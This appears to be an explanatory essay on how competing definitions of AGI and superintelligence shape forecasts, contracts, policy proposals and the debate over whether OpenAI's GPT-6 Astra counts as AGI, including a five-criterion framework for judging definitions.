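Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But superintelligence could still come first if it doesn't need robotic skills, since a system that excelled at everything except assembling a model car would fail the general AI question.

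The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about two milestones that ought to arrive together. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" applies the same standard to every occupation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives median forecasts of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, with a 10% chance of the former by 2027.

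An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A gap of 69 years between the forecasts for these two milestones therefore can't reflect a consistent view of how fast AI will progress. People apparently picture something different when they read "task" than when they read "occupation", and neither milestone has a named judge to decide when it has been reached.

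The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more demanding definition than Metaculus's in most respects. An AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question is whether most members of the expert panel will agree that AGI exists, so the experts judge their own forecasts. Their median forecast is an 80% chance of that agreement before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

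The median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, and without that condition the median would be later. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which happens after 2050.

Disagreement about progress is easiest to see when forecasters all use the same definition. The easiest way to see how the definition affects forecasts is to compare the same forecasters' answers under different definitions.

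| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Gap between dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general and general AI, October 2026 | website and date | definition | 3 years 2 months |
| AI Impacts: every task and every occupation | survey | wording | 69 years |
| Metaculus: general AI, October 2025 and October 2026 | definition | a year of evidence | 2 years 7 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts and superforecasters | definition | people | 3 years |
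| Metaculus's general AI and the Institute's AGI | nothing | everything | about 20 years |

People usually make the comparison in the last row when they say that one group expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050. This comparison can't show whether the groups disagree about AI.

Group medians can also hide real disagreement about progress. An older survey that Metaculus describes found that half of AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. These researchers were all answering the same question, but forecasters may not all have read the detailed criteria. Someone who thinks of general AI as "a machine like us" and someone who has the Ferrari task in mind are answering different questions on the same page.

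The AI Futures Project's milestones, such as the ability to automate 95% of American remote jobs, are specific enough to use in a quantitative model. But nobody is going to give a company 95% of those jobs to test its system, so the forecasters would have to judge from indirect evidence whether the system had reached the milestone.

### Contracts, campaigns and accords

When a forecasting site reaches a wrong verdict, someone loses points or play money. OpenAI and Microsoft once made commercial rights depend on the same kind of verdict, and Aguilera Briones traces how the arrangement changed. According to public reporting and the companies' later disclosures, OpenAI itself would determine whether it had reached AGI under the terms in force from 2019.

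In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights, including rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, until AGI arrived. OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. In April 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

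It is unclear from the published terms whether the panel still has anything to do, or why the companies made the change. Aguilera Briones warns that it would be a guess to conclude that they found it impossible to judge whether a system is AGI. The companies redesigned the arrangement twice within seven years, and calling a system AGI now has less effect on their business with each other.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development can be done safely, and strong public support. Scientists and the public would therefore judge when to lift the ban, but the statement does not specify who would decide which projects it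 covers.

That omission is a bigger problem for a ban than for a forecast. A ban on development has to apply before the system exists, so a regulator would have to predict what a training run will produce. The definition's terms "significantly" and "essentially all" would be hard to apply even to a finished system.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company has the promised controls without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent. This makes the accord easier to apply than the statement, but an auditor's report wouldn't show whether superintelligence had arrived.

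### A framework for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for deciding whether a definition is fit for public use. The approach comes from design science, a branch of research that builds and evaluates tools for practical problems. It doesn't say which systems are AGI. It scores a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Operationalizability is whether the definition gives a test on whose outcome competent people would agree.
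- Generality is whether the definition itself requires breadth, through a range of domains fixed in advance or through success in unfamiliar conditions.
- Explicitness on autonomy is whether it says if the system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- The reference standard is the group of humans, or other benchmark, that the system has to match.
- Procedural stability is whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time.

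A sixth criterion, the governance audit, has no score. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine the criteria into one number, because that number could hide that a company with a stake in the verdict controls a technically excellent test.

He applies the criteria to five families of definitions, each represented by one example.

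| Family | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
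| Speed of learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones then tests a claim he pieced together from public debate, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified only under the performance definition, and only if everyone accepted the choice of tasks. Under the economic definition, it remained undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy. Morris and colleagues had placed the systems at "Emerging", and the systems were not certified as AGI under either the psychometric definition or Chollet's.

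The claim sounds convincing partly because of the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires matching such a person in all ten domains, whereas someone making the claim can choose the tasks.

Performance definitions, the family that gives a yes verdict, thus score lowest, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Aguilera Briones wrote the performance example as a summary of popular claims, without specifying the tasks or the humans to compare against. The Strong Turing Test is also a performance definition, and it would score higher on the reference standard because it includes one. He also chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent evaluators would give the same scores.

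Some of the evidence is also out of date. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on the 24% scored by the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 puzzle competition. By October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score before 2027 to be about 96.5%. The framework can be updated with new scores, but its published verdicts describe the systems of 2025.

The criteria also suit one purpose better than others. Aguilera Briones designed them for adjudication, where a public verdict has consequences and the people affected need to trust it. A definition meant to trigger safety measures should trigger them early, even if that causes some false alarms. A definition in a commercial contract must produce few false alarms, because each one transfers money or rights. Forecasters need a rule that follows measurable trends. So the Metaculus criteria may be good enough for a forecast but unsuitable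 for a law.

He adds that most countries import such definitions, buying and regulating AI by thresholds that foreign companies and researchers wrote and can revise. He thinks each state should be able to examine an imported definition of AGI, dispute it and refuse changes to it, but he doesn't want every state to invent its own. He acknowledges that he would benefit professionally if governments took up this programme.

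### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back and say AGI was created around this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said of GPT-6 Astra, as Live Science reports. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

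OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and says it "saturates" several benchmarks. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and declared that AGI had arrived, without offering a definition or additional evidence.

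Five definitions give different verdicts on the same model.

| Definition | Rule | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tier, in Chen and colleagues | gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving, competent creative and practical reasoning | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4; Chen and colleagues had already passed weaker models | met |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | highly autonomous, and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on automating workflows, 59.3% on office tasks; no test of the economy's work as a whole | not met if physical work counts; cannot be decided if only mental work does |
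| AGI, in Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten domains | no score in August 2026, when GPT-5 was the latest model with one | cannot be decided |
| First general AI, on Metaculus | two-hour Turing test, model car, exam questions, programming | nothing had settled the question by late October 2026 | not met |
| ASI, in the AI Futures Project | leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional at nearly every cognitive task | the same workflow and office scores, which fall well short of automating 95% of remote jobs | not met |

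The only clear verdict of "met" depends on accepting Chen and colleagues' view that test results are good evidence of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rejected that view for earlier models and could reject it for Astra on the same grounds.

OpenAI's own definition requires both breadth and autonomy, as Business Standard explains, and Astra's main progress is in autonomy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in 75 minutes. These scores must include partial credit, at least for Sol, which completed only 27.3% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's run. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multistep workflow.

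If physical work counts towards the charter's total, a system without a body has to be better than people at almost everything done on a computer, since fully remote jobs account for only 46% of American wages. Astra's score of 41.4% makes that very unlikely. If only mental work counts, Astra needs to be better than people at just over half of it. None of these benchmarks is a representative sample of mental work, and without scores for professionals on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4% is better or worse than they would do.

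Informed readers have disagreed before about whether a model meets the one-sentence definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that the much weaker Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and argued that people should set out clearer milestones, whoever was right.

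ARC Prize's reason for not calling Astra AGI applies to any harness. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, so even a score of 99.9% on every harness couldn't show whether a system can run a clinic.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that announcing AGI without first defining the term confuses the debate. According to Expansión, he also argued that Astra has made important advances in areas such as programming but still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, and that good benchmark results alone don't establish general ability.

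In a passage that gleem quotes in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus calls Astra a genuine advance. He feels vindicated because it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he has urged on AI developers for almost a decade. ARC Prize describes something similar, reporting that Astra wrote itself notes in its own algebraic shorthand while playing. The notes recorded where objects were and which actions had to happen in what order.

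Marcus's complaint about undefined announcements is fair to Huang, who gave no definition. His appeal to "conventional definitions" is weaker, because there are several and Astra meets at least one. But Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and colleagues, and someone could settle the dispute under that definition by testing Astra in all ten domains and publishing the score. To count for Manifold's market, they would have to do this by early March 2027.
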